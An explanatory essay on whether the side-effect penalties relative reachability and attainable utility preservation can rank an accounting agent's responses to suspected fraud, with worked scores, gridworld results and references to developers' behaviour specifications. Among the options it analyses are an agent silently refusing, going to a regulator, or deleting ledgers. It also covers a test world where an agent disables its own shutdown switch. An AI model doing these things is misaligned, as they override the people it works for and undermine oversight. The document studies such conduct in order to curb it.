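# Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation as scores for an AI agent's refusals and interventions

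## The options open to an agent and the idea of scoring them

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are two formulas from AI safety research. Each scores how much an agent, a program that acts toward a goal, has disturbed things its task did not require it to disturb. Relative reachability counts the situations that an action makes unreachable. Attainable utility preservation measures how an action changes what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. Researchers devised both for simulated robots that might, for example, knock something over while crossing a room. An agent that keeps a company's books can do other kinds of damage, including while objecting to an instruction. It is an open question whether either formula can rank such objections from mild to drastic.

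### The accounting case

A manager tells an accounting agent to file a financial report. The agent has read the ledgers and suspects that the report is false. It can file anyway, raise its concern with the manager, decline silently, inform the regulator, or delete the ledgers so that nobody can complete the report.

Four yes-or-no facts describe the case. Each begins at no, can change to yes, and never changes back.

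| Option | Report filed | Manager told | Regulator told | Ledgers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | yes | no | no | no |
| Raise the concern | no | yes | no | no |
| Decline silently | no | no | no | no |
| Inform the regulator | no | no | yes | no |
| Delete the ledgers | no | no | no | yes |

The agent can do several of these things one after another, so the four facts, each with two possible values, can occur in any of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The one-way rule is fairly realistic, since a company can correct a report but cannot undo having filed it, and a manager who has heard the suspicion will remember it. For the ledgers, the rule holds only if there is no backup.

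The description leaves out a lot, including whether the report is false and what the manager or the regulator would do next. These omissions keep it small enough to work through by hand.

Ranking the options is useful mostly because the agent only suspects fraud. If it is wrong, a word with the manager wastes a few minutes, a report to the regulator may start an inquiry into an innocent company, and deleting the ledgers destroys the records that would have cleared the matter up. If it is right, filing makes it a party to fraud, and a quiet word with a manager who is behind the fraud may achieve nothing. A developer would like the agent to start with the mildest response that has a chance of working, and to stop and ask a person before trying anything drastic. "Drastic" is an informal judgment here, meaning that a response goes far beyond the ordinary, authorised ways of objecting. A developer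 could rank five options by hand, but an agent with access to email, files and payment systems has far more, and nobody can list them in advance. A formula that could score any action would solve this problem, and a developer could then set a threshold above which the agent has to ask.

### What two developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document for the Claude models a constitution, and OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised on October 29, 2026. Both describe intended conduct, which sometimes differs from actual conduct. *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its ideals. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", a line cited in the German trade article *OpenAIs Model Spec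 regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026).

Anthropic wants Claude to be open about declining. According to the passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude may keep its reasons to itself but should make clear that it is not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". If it does only part of a task, it should say so, and it should not hand over deliberately poor work while implying that this is its best. An accounting agent that followed this passage could withhold its suspicion but could not let the manager go on believing that the report was on its way. The silent refusal in the table therefore fails Anthropic's standard. An agent that openly declined without giving reasons would meet the standard but fall in the same row, because "manager told" refers to the suspicion, so the table would need a fifth fact to separate the two refusals.

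In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) treated refusal as an exception. Its models were to obey users and developers unless an instruction fell into specific categories that called for refusal or for a "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as is safe. That version is out of date, but in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the newer version and found the chain of command (the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users) fundamentally unchanged.

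The 2026 text gives more attention to raising concerns. Under a new section on human oversight, the model should make errors and risks visible and not interfere with monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz reports that it should also flag disagreements with decisions. KIberblick recounts an OpenAI example close to the accounting case, in which an agent pays invoices automatically but checks with the user first if a supplier's bank details have changed.

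In a passage of the 2026 text that is also relevant to acting alone, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it would be substituting its own judgment for a person's. In the example, a user is about to send an angry email, and the model should point out what the user may have overlooked. OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from itself. Applied to the accounting case, this favours telling the manager over bypassing them, though the email example is weak support for a rule about regulators.

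In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an explanation that predates the revision, OpenAI expects an agent to fill in missing details by itself "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm in the 2026 version includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. The model must also treat its side effects as real, even when the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. In the same revision, OpenAI moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from the root level, which only the Spec itself can set, to the user level, where an explicit instruction from the user overrides it. Mowshowitz regrets the move but passes on an AI model's opinion that it changes little in practice.

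None of these provisions includes a unit for measuring side effects. An agent that has to control its side effects needs some idea of which of two is larger, and OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants its models to show good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Research on side-effect penalties offers several such units.

### States, actions and the penalty

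The formulas belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. A state describes the situation at one moment as fully as the model allows; in the accounting case it is a list of four answers. An action is what the agent does in one step, and it leads to a new state, sometimes with an element of chance, since a message to the regulator might bounce. A policy is a rule for which action the agent takes in each state, for instance "if nobody has told the manager, tell the manager; otherwise do nothing". The reward is the number the agent receives for taking an action in a state.

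Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that is three steps away is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, now. The no-op is the action of doing nothing for one step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. In the accounting case, a silent refusal has the same effect as a no-op, since neither changes any of the four facts.

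A side-effect penalty is a number subtracted from the agent's reward. Krakovna and colleagues write the result like this:

total reward = task reward − β × d(state reached; baseline)

The baseline is the situation the action's result is compared with, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure, d, is the formula for how far the result is from the baseline. The weight β sets how much deviation matters relative to the task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use the same three-part form and note that it covers most proposals in the literature. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation differ in the formula used for d.

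Two examples from Krakovna and colleagues show what the weight is for. In one, an agent has to get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both agents would by default do something irreversible, but the designer wants to stop only the first. A flat ban on irreversible acts would stop both, regardless of how much the omelette was valued.

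With a penalty, an agent can avoid breaking the vase and still break eggs for the omelette. In an invented example, walking through the vase earns a task reward of 10, and walking round it earns 9 because the detour takes longer. Making the omelette earns 10 and not making it earns 0. A broken vase and a few broken eggs each count as a deviation of 0.2, and the detour and the uncooked breakfast count as none. The penalty is the deviation multiplied by a weight β. The agent walks round the vase if 0.2β is more than 1, which means β is above 5. It still makes the omelette if 0.2β is less than 10, which means β is below 50. Any β between 5 and 50 gives both results.

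### From vases to objections

Ranking objections is a new use for these penalties, and they are only partly suited to it. In the vase example, the agent is clearly supposed to get to B, and the penalty only helps choose how it gets there. In the accounting case, it is unclear whether the agent should do the task at all, and four of the five options leave it undone.

The task reward has to be left out of the formula. Otherwise, the ranking of filing would depend on how large a reward somebody attached to it, which is no guide to how drastic the alternatives are. The weight can also be dropped, because it multiplies every deviation alike and cannot change their order as long as it is positive. The score of an option is then d, its deviation from the baseline.

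Lindner and colleagues explain that penalties of this kind rest on an assumption that people have already arranged the environment to suit themselves, so a large change to it is probably for the worse. This assumption is reasonable for a vase, which is usually where someone wants it, but much less so for a company that is about to publish false accounts. Lindner and colleagues also stress that some impact is neutral and some is positive.

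Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalty in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares, and they say explicitly that they do not claim a complete solution even to the problem of side effects. Success at protecting vases is weak evidence that the penalty would work in cases involving regulators. These limits don't rule out using it to score refusals and interventions. One of the paper's opening examples of a side effect is deleting files unnecessarily, and the worst option in the accounting case is a deletion.

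### What a consistent ranking would have to survive

A ranking of options by mildness should at least contain no cycles. If raising a concern is milder than informing the regulator, and informing the regulator is milder than deleting the ledgers, then deleting the ledgers should not rank as milder than raising a concern. Any fixed numerical score meets this requirement, because numbers are ordered. Even a score that counts the letters in each option's name meets it, so the absence of cycles doesn't show that a score measures mildness.

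A more useful requirement is that the order of the options should stay the same under changes that shouldn't matter. Four such changes are worth checking, because each corresponds to a choice someone has to make before either formula can produce a number.

An option's score depends partly on the default it is compared with. Most of this research uses doing nothing as the default, on the assumption that this is harmless. Lindner and colleagues point out that it often isn't, since an agent that does nothing while driving on a highway will probably crash. An accounting agent that has filed every quarterly report for three years could just as well have "file the report" as its default. The choice of default determines whether declining or filing counts as no deviation. That choice can have right and wrong answers, as it plainly does on the highway, but whoever makes it has then already done part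 of the ranking by hand and has to defend that part separately.

The order of the acts can also vary. Suppose the agent tells the manager on Monday and the regulator on Tuesday, or the other way round. In a real office the order matters a great deal, because a manager who hears first has a chance to put things right before any outsider knows. In the four-fact version nobody reacts between the two acts, so the total score should be the same in either order. Informing the regulator also shouldn't be scored as milder than telling the manager merely because it happened second.

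The engineer also has to choose how fine the description is. "Ledgers deleted" is one fact in the table, but it could as easily have been twelve, one for each month's ledger, which would make 15 facts and 32,768 states for the same office and the same deletion. There is no natural stopping point. Lindner and colleagues repeat a warning from Armstrong and Levinstein against descriptions so fine that the agent bases its decisions on irrelevant details, as when a program that forecasts online sales models every potential customer separately. They add that a more advanced system might do better by changing how it represents the world, and the designers would then have no control over how fine the description is. If the ranking depends on fineness, an upgrade to the agent could reorder its objections without anyone deciding that it should.

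The sample of auxiliary goals matters only for attainable utility preservation. An auxiliary goal is one that the agent isn't asked to pursue and that is used only to measure what its actions change. The possible goals are endless, such as keeping the ledgers complete, keeping the regulator uninformed, or getting the report filed by Friday, so a designer has to select some. Selecting many goals about records will tend to make the deletion's effect look large, while selecting many about who knows what will tend to do the same for the two options that involve telling somebody something. If two samples drawn by the same method put telling the regulator and the deletion in opposite orders, the developer has no reason to train an agent on either order.

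## Relative reachability: counting the states an action puts out of reach

### Getting back to the start

Relative reachability grew out of a simpler penalty that depends only on whether the agent can still return to where it was. That idea comes from work on machines that may cause damage while learning by trial and error. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, defined safety through ergodicity, the property that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Most physical systems lack this property because some actions can't be undone, such as a rover driving into a crater too steep to climb out of.

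Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, used the idea to block actions. They trained one policy to do the task and another to put everything back. Before each action, their program estimated how well the second policy could recover from it. If the estimate was below a threshold, the program blocked the action and the resetting policy took over. When a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this estimate is the probability that the reset succeeds. In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of resets from outside by 78% without slowing learning.

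To turn this into a penalty, one needs a number for how easily an agent can get from one state, x, to another, y. The number is called reachability:

R(x; y) = the maximum, over all policies, of E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over any randomness. The further away a state is, the lower its reachability. Reachability is 1 for the state the agent is already in and 0 for a state it can never get to, because N is then infinite.

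With a discount factor of exactly 1, distance no longer matters. Reachability is then the highest probability, over all policies, of ever arriving:

R(x; y) = the maximum, over all policies, of P(N < ∞)

In a world without chance, such as the accounting case, reachability is 1 if there is a route and 0 otherwise. The older penalty, unreachability, is 1 − R(current state; baseline).

The unreachability penalty hits its maximum once the agent has made the baseline unreachable, so further damage adds nothing to it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, point out that an agent would receive the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, a short explainer on the paper, calls this the "what the hell effect". The problem is worst when the task itself requires something irreversible,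 because the agent then receives the full penalty whatever else it does. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) later give an example in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, where a cook who has to break an egg would receive no extra penalty for also setting the kitchen on fire.

### From one state to all of them

Relative reachability replaces the single question about the baseline with the same question about every state. For each state, one takes its reachability from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from where the agent is now. Negative results count as zero, and the score is the average:

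d(s; b) = (1 / number of states) × the sum, over all states x, of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state and b is the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues used the sum in the 2018 version of the paper and called reachability "coverage". They switched to the average in the 2019 revision, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. Averaging instead of summing doesn't change the ranking for a fixed set of states.

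One example has two vases and four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, or both broken. The agent can reach all four from the start. Once it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Breaking the second vase as well leaves only one reachable state and raises the score to 0.75. Unreachability would be 1 in both cases.

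Setting negative results to zero matters because an action can make some states reachable and others unreachable. If gains could cancel losses, an agent could destroy one thing, create another, and receive no penalty. Relative reachability counts the full loss and ignores the gain.

### The box in the corner

The standard demonstration is Box, a puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test worlds for reinforcement-learning agents. A box blocks the agent's way to its goal, and the agent can push it but not pull it. The shortest route requires pushing the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and could still push it back.

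The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move, so the short route of five moves earns 45 and the long route of seven moves earns 43. The designers also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. On that score, the short route earns only 35 because it leaves the box in a corner, while the long route still earns 43. An agent that considers only its reward will therefore take the short route, and a good penalty has to outweigh the two-point difference in reward.

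The unreachability penalty can't distinguish between the two routes. After the agent pushes the box to the right, it can push the box back, but it then stands on the wrong side of the box, so the two can never both be in their original places again. Both routes therefore make the starting state unreachable and incur the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter one.

Relative reachability separates the two routes because it covers all the other arrangements of agent and box. The agent can still reach many of them when the box is on the right, but once the box is in the corner, the agent can no longer reach any arrangement that has the box somewhere else.

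Krakovna and colleagues tested this in 2018 with an agent that learned by trial and error, keeping a table of how good each action was in each state. The agent reached the optimal score of 43 with relative reachability for every penalty weight between 0.05 and 2. No weight worked with the older penalty. At low weights the agent pushed the box into the corner, and at high weights its performance didn't settle within 20,000 attempts. A third penalty, which measured how far the agent and the box were from their baseline positions, also failed, because moving the box one square down puts it as far from its baseline position as moving it one square right. The 2019 revision also varied the baseline. Relative reachability passed, but unreachability failed under every baseline tested, so the fault lies in the deviation measure.

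Other results from the same group fit this explanation. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues rewarded agents for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. They proved that in deterministic worlds, with a baseline included, this reward gives the same incentives as relative reachability. On Box, the future-task agent avoided the corner, but an agent rewarded for reversibility did not. In another puzzle, with two boxes and two coins, collecting a coin is irreversible. There the reversibility agent ruined both boxes, as did an agent with no penalty, while the future-task agent ruined neither.

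*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) later used Box to test Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, describing the grid without mentioning that the corner mattered. Both models mostly pushed the box into the corner, and instructions to reason step by step didn't help. Once they received a warning after each unsafe move and could write themselves rules between rounds, both typically scored 43. However, the warnings came from the hidden score, so somebody already had to know what was unsafe. A side-effect penalty is meant to work without that knowledge, and relative reachability did so on Box. But Box contains one movable object and nobody who can learn anything, so it is weak evidence of how the penalty would work in an office.

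### The accounting case

The accounting case has 16 states and no randomness. The baseline is the silent refusal, and there is no discounting for now. From the baseline, the agent can reach all 16 states, including its current one, because it can turn any combination of facts to "yes".

If the agent tells the manager, it can no longer reach the eight states in which the manager has not heard, but it can still reach the other eight. The score is 8/16, or 0.5. Filing the report, informing the regulator and deleting the ledgers each get the same score, since each permanently changes one fact to "yes".

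| What the agent has done | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined silently | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Filed the report | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Told the manager | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Told the regulator | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Deleted the ledgers | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Any two of these four acts | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Any three | 2 | 1 | 0.875 |
| All four | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 |

Each further act halves the number of reachable states, so k irreversible changes score 1 − 2^(−k). This improves on unreachability, which is 1 for everything except silence. But it doesn't help to choose among the four acts, because people cannot unlearn what they have heard. Telling the manager is therefore as permanent as reporting to the regulator, and both are as permanent as the deletion.

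The tie also defeats the plan to make the agent ask a person before doing anything drastic. With a threshold below 0.5, the agent would have to ask before raising a concern, but asking the manager for permission to raise its suspicion would already reveal it. With a threshold of 0.5 or more, the agent could delete the ledgers without asking anyone.

A better way of measuring distance between these states would not break the tie. Swapping the labels "manager told" and "ledgers deleted" throughout the case doesn't change which states lead to which. Relative reachability depends only on those transitions, so it must give both acts the same score.

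Telling the acts apart requires information that isn't in the map. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. If every state with intact ledgers counts three times as much as every state without them, deleting the ledgers scores 0.75 and the other three acts stay at 0.5. To score going to the regulator higher than going to the manager, a developer would have to add weight to the states in which the regulator knows nothing. That is legitimate, but the score would then reflect the developer's own judgment that going to the regulator is more serious.

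Engineers who sort the actions of today's agents by reversibility have run into the same problem. The scheme in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) gives the same label, "irreversible", to sending an email and to deleting a file from a remote store that the agent's software doesn't control. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) lists several earlier approaches to unrequested changes, including penalties on unreachable states and methods that learn from the order of observations which actions are reversible.

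*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which also cites relative reachability as a precedent, uses five classes and a special rule for disclosure to outsiders, which relative reachability lacks. It counts an action as exactly reversible only if no outside party has seen, received or acted on the change. Deliberately sending content to outsiders therefore belongs in the top class, even if somebody can delete the message afterwards. Under this rule, a report to the regulator is clearly in the top class, while a word with a manager inside the company plausibly isn't.

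The rule is sensible, but people wrote it, and applying it takes judgment. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the scheme's ratings with AI assistance, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and 67 were higher, partly because of different assumptions about who might observe a change. Waghmare and Sufi also say that reversibility should not replace an assessment of how severe an action is or whether anyone authorised it. In the accounting case, severity and authorisation account for most of the difference between the manager and the regulator.

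### One act after another

So far, each score compares the agent's final situation with the one that would follow a silent refusal. For a sequence of acts, one can instead compare each act with doing nothing at that step. Krakovna and colleagues adopted this stepwise comparison in the 2019 revision, so that the agent is penalized only once for each change.

Suppose the agent tells the manager on Monday and the regulator on Tuesday. Monday's act scores 0.5, as before. If the agent did nothing on Tuesday, eight states would still be reachable. Telling the regulator leaves four, so the loss is 4 out of 16, or 0.25. If the agent told the regulator first, that act would score 0.5 and telling the manager would score 0.25.

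| Act | Manager first | Regulator first |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the manager | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Telling the regulator | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The total is the same in either order, and it equals the score for two acts in the earlier table. So relative reachability passes half of the test for the order of acts, but it fails the other half because an act gets a lower score merely for coming second. For example, telling the manager adds half as much to the score if the regulator already knows.

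Lindner and colleagues note that a stepwise comparison ignores everything the agent did before the latest step. Earlier acts still affect the score, because they leave fewer reachable states to lose while the divisor stays at 16.

This doesn't distort the ranking at any one moment, since all the remaining acts tie again at the new, lower score. But it causes a problem when a developer sets a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the agent has to ask permission before its first irreversible act, whatever that is. If that act is talking to the manager, deleting the ledgers afterwards scores 0.25 and needs no permission. The mild first step that a developer hopes for therefore lowers the score of every later step.

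The "what the hell effect" is therefore weaker but still present. Krakovna and colleagues required only that the total grow with each irreversible act, and it does, but very slowly after the first few. With enough vases in the room, breaking ten scores about 0.999 and breaking a hundred scores less than a thousandth more, so relative reachability can distinguish breaking one vase from breaking a hundred but can barely distinguish ten from a hundred.

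This defect is easier to fix than the tie. Dividing the loss by the number of states reachable from the baseline at that step, instead of by all 16, gives each act a penalty of 0.5 whenever it occurs. This changes the published formula, and all four acts still tie.

### Changes that take time to undo

Suppose the company keeps a backup, so the agent can restore the ledgers after deleting them. Without discounting, the deletion then scores 0, the same as saying nothing, because every state the agent could reach before is still reachable. Telling the manager, the most ordinary option in the case, still scores 0.5, so it counts as less mild than the deletion, which is the worst option.

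Discounting corrects part of this. If restoring the ledgers takes n steps, every state with intact ledgers becomes n steps further away and loses a fraction 1 − γ^n of its reachability. Assume that every other act takes one step, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the stages of the restoration don't count as separate states. The reachabilities of the eight states with intact ledgers then add up to 1.9³, or about 6.86, before the deletion, so the score is 6.86/16 × (1 − 0.9^n).

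| Steps needed to restore the ledgers | Score of deletion, no discounting | Score of deletion, discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Never (no backup) | 0.5 | 0.43 |

A deletion that takes a long time to repair now gets a larger penalty than one the agent can fix at once, which seems right. But telling the manager also gets a penalty of 0.43 with this discount factor, because no number of steps makes the manager forget. Discounting narrows the gap between this and a deletion with a backup, but the deletion gets the smaller penalty for every discount factor between 0 and 1. Discounting also leaves the other ties in place and barely changes the effect of sequence, with a second irreversible act getting a penalty of 0.23 after a first that got 0.43.

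Krakovna conceded in 2018 that people may care about some effects that don't reduce anyone's future options. Secretly removing a company's ledgers for an afternoon is surely one of them. The records come back, but the agent has kept the people in charge from using them in the meantime, and the count of states doesn't reflect that.

Some recent schemes for AI agents also grade actions by what it takes to undo them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can only compensate for at some cost, and those that nothing can reverse or compensate for. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes pricing agents' risks as an insurer would, explicitly covers financial ledgers and messages to third parties. It compares an action with a no-op, much as relative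 reachability does, and counts a change as a side effect only if the agent cannot undo it alone within agreed limits of time and cost.

Discounted reachability counts only the steps needed to reach a state, not their cost. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a cost term. Without one, damaged ledgers would count as almost undamaged if a recovery firm could restore them overnight, even for a ruinous fee.

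## Attainable utility preservation: measuring changes in what an agent could achieve

Relative reachability weights every state equally, whether or not anyone would want to be in it. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead measures changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. In the accounting case, AUP can score telling the manager differently from telling the regulator, but only because of the goals the developer lists.

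### Leaving room for correction

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the problem that designers often give an agent the wrong goal. It describes goal-setting as a game with many rounds. In each round, the designers supply a reward, the agent acts on it, and the designers see what went wrong and improve the reward for the next round. An early mistake does little harm if a later round can fix it. In the paper's example, if a faulty reward sends a factory robot to the wrong place, the designers can correct the reward and lose little. But if it leads the robot to break an expensive machine, the correction comes too late, because the robot can no longer make anything that requires the machine.

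The agent should therefore stay able to serve the correct goal, but nobody can tell it which goal that is, because if they could, the mistake would not have happened. Turner and colleagues propose that the agent stay able to pursue a range of other goals, in the hope that this also keeps it able to pursue the correct one, even if that goal is not among them. For example, a broken machine is bad for every goal that involves its products, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue some of those goals also protects its ability to pursue the rest.

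This reasoning fits the accounting case fairly well. If the manager finds out that the figures are wrong and asks for an accurate report, an agent that has only declined or raised its concern can start at once, while one that has deleted the ledgers has nothing to work from. The reasoning also counts against filing the false report, because the agent could not then obey an instruction to hold it back.

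### From Q-values to a penalty

The formula uses Q-values, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. An action's Q-value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards discounted. Each goal has its own Q-values. If the goal is to have intact ledgers at the end, and achieving it earns a reward of 1, then doing nothing has a Q-value of 1 and deleting the ledgers has a Q-value of 0.

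The penalty for taking action a in state s adds up these differences over all auxiliary goals:

penalty(s, a) = the sum, over all auxiliary goals i, of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

The vertical bars remove the sign, so a gain in ability counts as much as a loss. The penalty counts gains mainly because an agent that avoids being switched off has gained ability.

Q-values have no natural unit. If a designer multiplies all the auxiliary rewards by ten, the penalty also grows tenfold, though nothing about the agent's situation has changed. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by the total that the agent could achieve after doing nothing for one step:

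scale(s) = the sum, over all auxiliary goals i, of Q_i(s, no-op)

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The weight λ corresponds to β in the general formula. In most of the test worlds, the agent earns 1 for reaching a target square, which also ends the attempt. Nothing more is achievable after that, so every auxiliary Q-value drops to zero and the penalty equals the scale, leaving the agent with 1 − λ. At the default weight of 0.67 the agent gains 0.33 by finishing, but at any weight above 1 it never finishes. A designer can start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough.

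Krakovna and colleagues write the measure in the form they use for relative reachability, as an average difference between two states:

d(s; b) = (1 / number of goals) × the sum, over all goals i, of |V_i(b) − V_i(s)|

Here V_i(s) is the attainable utility of goal i, the most the agent can expect to achieve for that goal from state s. Relative reachability is a special case that counts only losses and uses one goal per state, with a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise. The attainable utility of such a goal is the discounted value of reaching the state, which equals the state's reachability. Krakovna and colleagues add the condition that the agent can't reach the state again later in the same attempt, because it would then collect the reward more than once. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by capping the values at 1.

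For the accounting case, this means 16 goals, each with a reward of 1 if the case ends in one particular combination of answers. Telling the manager scores 0.5 again. The two formulas therefore differ mainly in which goals they include and whether they count gains.

### The five test worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. In each, the agent can move in four directions or do nothing, for at most 20 steps. Completing the task is worth 1 point, and a hidden score subtracts 2 points if the agent causes the side effect.

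| World | Task | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Reach a square | Pushing a crate into a corner |
| Damage | Reach a square | Bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth |
| Correction | Reach a square | Disabling a switch that would turn the agent off after two steps |
| Offset | Take a vase off a conveyor belt | Putting the vase back so that it is lost after all |
| Interference | Reach a square | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person |

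Options is the box puzzle under another name. In Correction, the agent cannot finish the task without interfering with the switch, so the best outcome is an unfinished task.

By default, the agent had 30 auxiliary goals, each of which assigned every state its own random reward between 0 and 1. A goal might assign 0.9 to one position of the agent and crate and 0.2 to a nearly identical position. The goals contained no information about what the designers wanted to protect. The agent learned the Q-values for these goals by trial and error.

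In the full version of AUP, the agent compares acting once and then doing nothing until the ninth step with doing nothing the whole time. The other versions in the table each change one part of this. "Yes" means the agent achieved the best outcome.

| Version | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP looking one step ahead | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
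| AUP counting only losses | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP compared with the starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP compared with never having acted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The one-step version fails Correction because its comparison counts what the agent could still do after waiting one step. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with the study's discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. The full version compares against a case in which the shutdown happens, which makes the penalty far larger.

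Relative reachability failed two worlds that full AUP passed, but this isn't good evidence that measuring attainable goals works better than measuring reachable states. The version of relative reachability in the study also differed from full AUP in counting only losses and in comparing the agent's situation with one where it had never acted. AUP also failed Correction when it counted only losses, and it also failed Offset when it used that comparison. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five worlds if it used AUP's design choices, and Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), states that it would. Krakovna and colleagues similarly found that both measures did well on the box puzzle and two worlds with conveyor belts when they used the stepwise comparison.

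### Why random goals were enough

When Turner and colleagues varied the number of auxiliary goals, five were enough. They take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together. If the abilities were unrelated, one would expect to draw an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". They compare this to how going hiking makes it harder to get to the airport quickly, although the two are unrelated.

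In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner gave two intuitive reasons. An agent that dies can no longer pursue any goal, and one that becomes faster can probably pursue most goals better. But Turner said that there was no formal explanation in 2019, and that this prompted later work on why so many goals favour keeping options open.

The five worlds support the idea only for a narrow kind of situation. Each contains an agent with five possible actions and very few other objects. A crate stuck in a corner rules out a large share of all possible arrangements, and a random goal assigns some value to every arrangement, so the loss will show up with almost any small set of random goals. The worlds' small size can't fully explain why random goals work, since *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports good results with a single random goal in SafeLife's larger simulated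 worlds.

A more basic limitation of the study for ranking objections is that each world contains only one side effect, which the agent either causes or avoids. The agent never has to choose between a small side effect and a serious one. The results therefore show that the penalty can be large enough to deter an agent, but they provide little evidence that a larger penalty means a more serious act.

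### Scores for the accounting case

Suppose a developer chooses four auxiliary goals for the accounting agent: the regulator has not been told, the ledgers are intact, the report is filed, and the manager knows about the suspicion. Each goal is worth 1 if it holds at the end and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The table shows the highest value the agent can still achieve for each goal after each option.

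| Option | Regulator not told | Ledgers intact | Report filed | Manager aware | AUP score | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline silently | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise the concern | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| File | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Inform the regulator | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Delete the ledgers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Telling the manager scores 0 because it doesn't change whether the goal is attainable, since a silent agent could still tell the manager later. Telling the regulator permanently rules out one of the four goals, so the penalty is 1, the scale is 4, and the score is 0.25. Deleting the ledgers gets the same score for the same reason.

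AUP therefore distinguishes raising a concern inside the company from alerting an outsider, which relative reachability couldn't do. With a threshold of 0.2, the agent can speak to the manager freely but has to ask before it contacts the regulator or deletes anything.

The acts get different scores only because the list includes one goal that favours a manager who knows and another that favours a regulator who doesn't. Random goals of the kind used in the gridworlds would on average treat the four facts alike, so all four acts would tie again. The hand-picked list has some basis, since many companies would rather hear about a problem before a regulator does. But whoever wrote it had already decided that telling the regulator is the more serious act, just as a developer would by adding weights to relative reachability.

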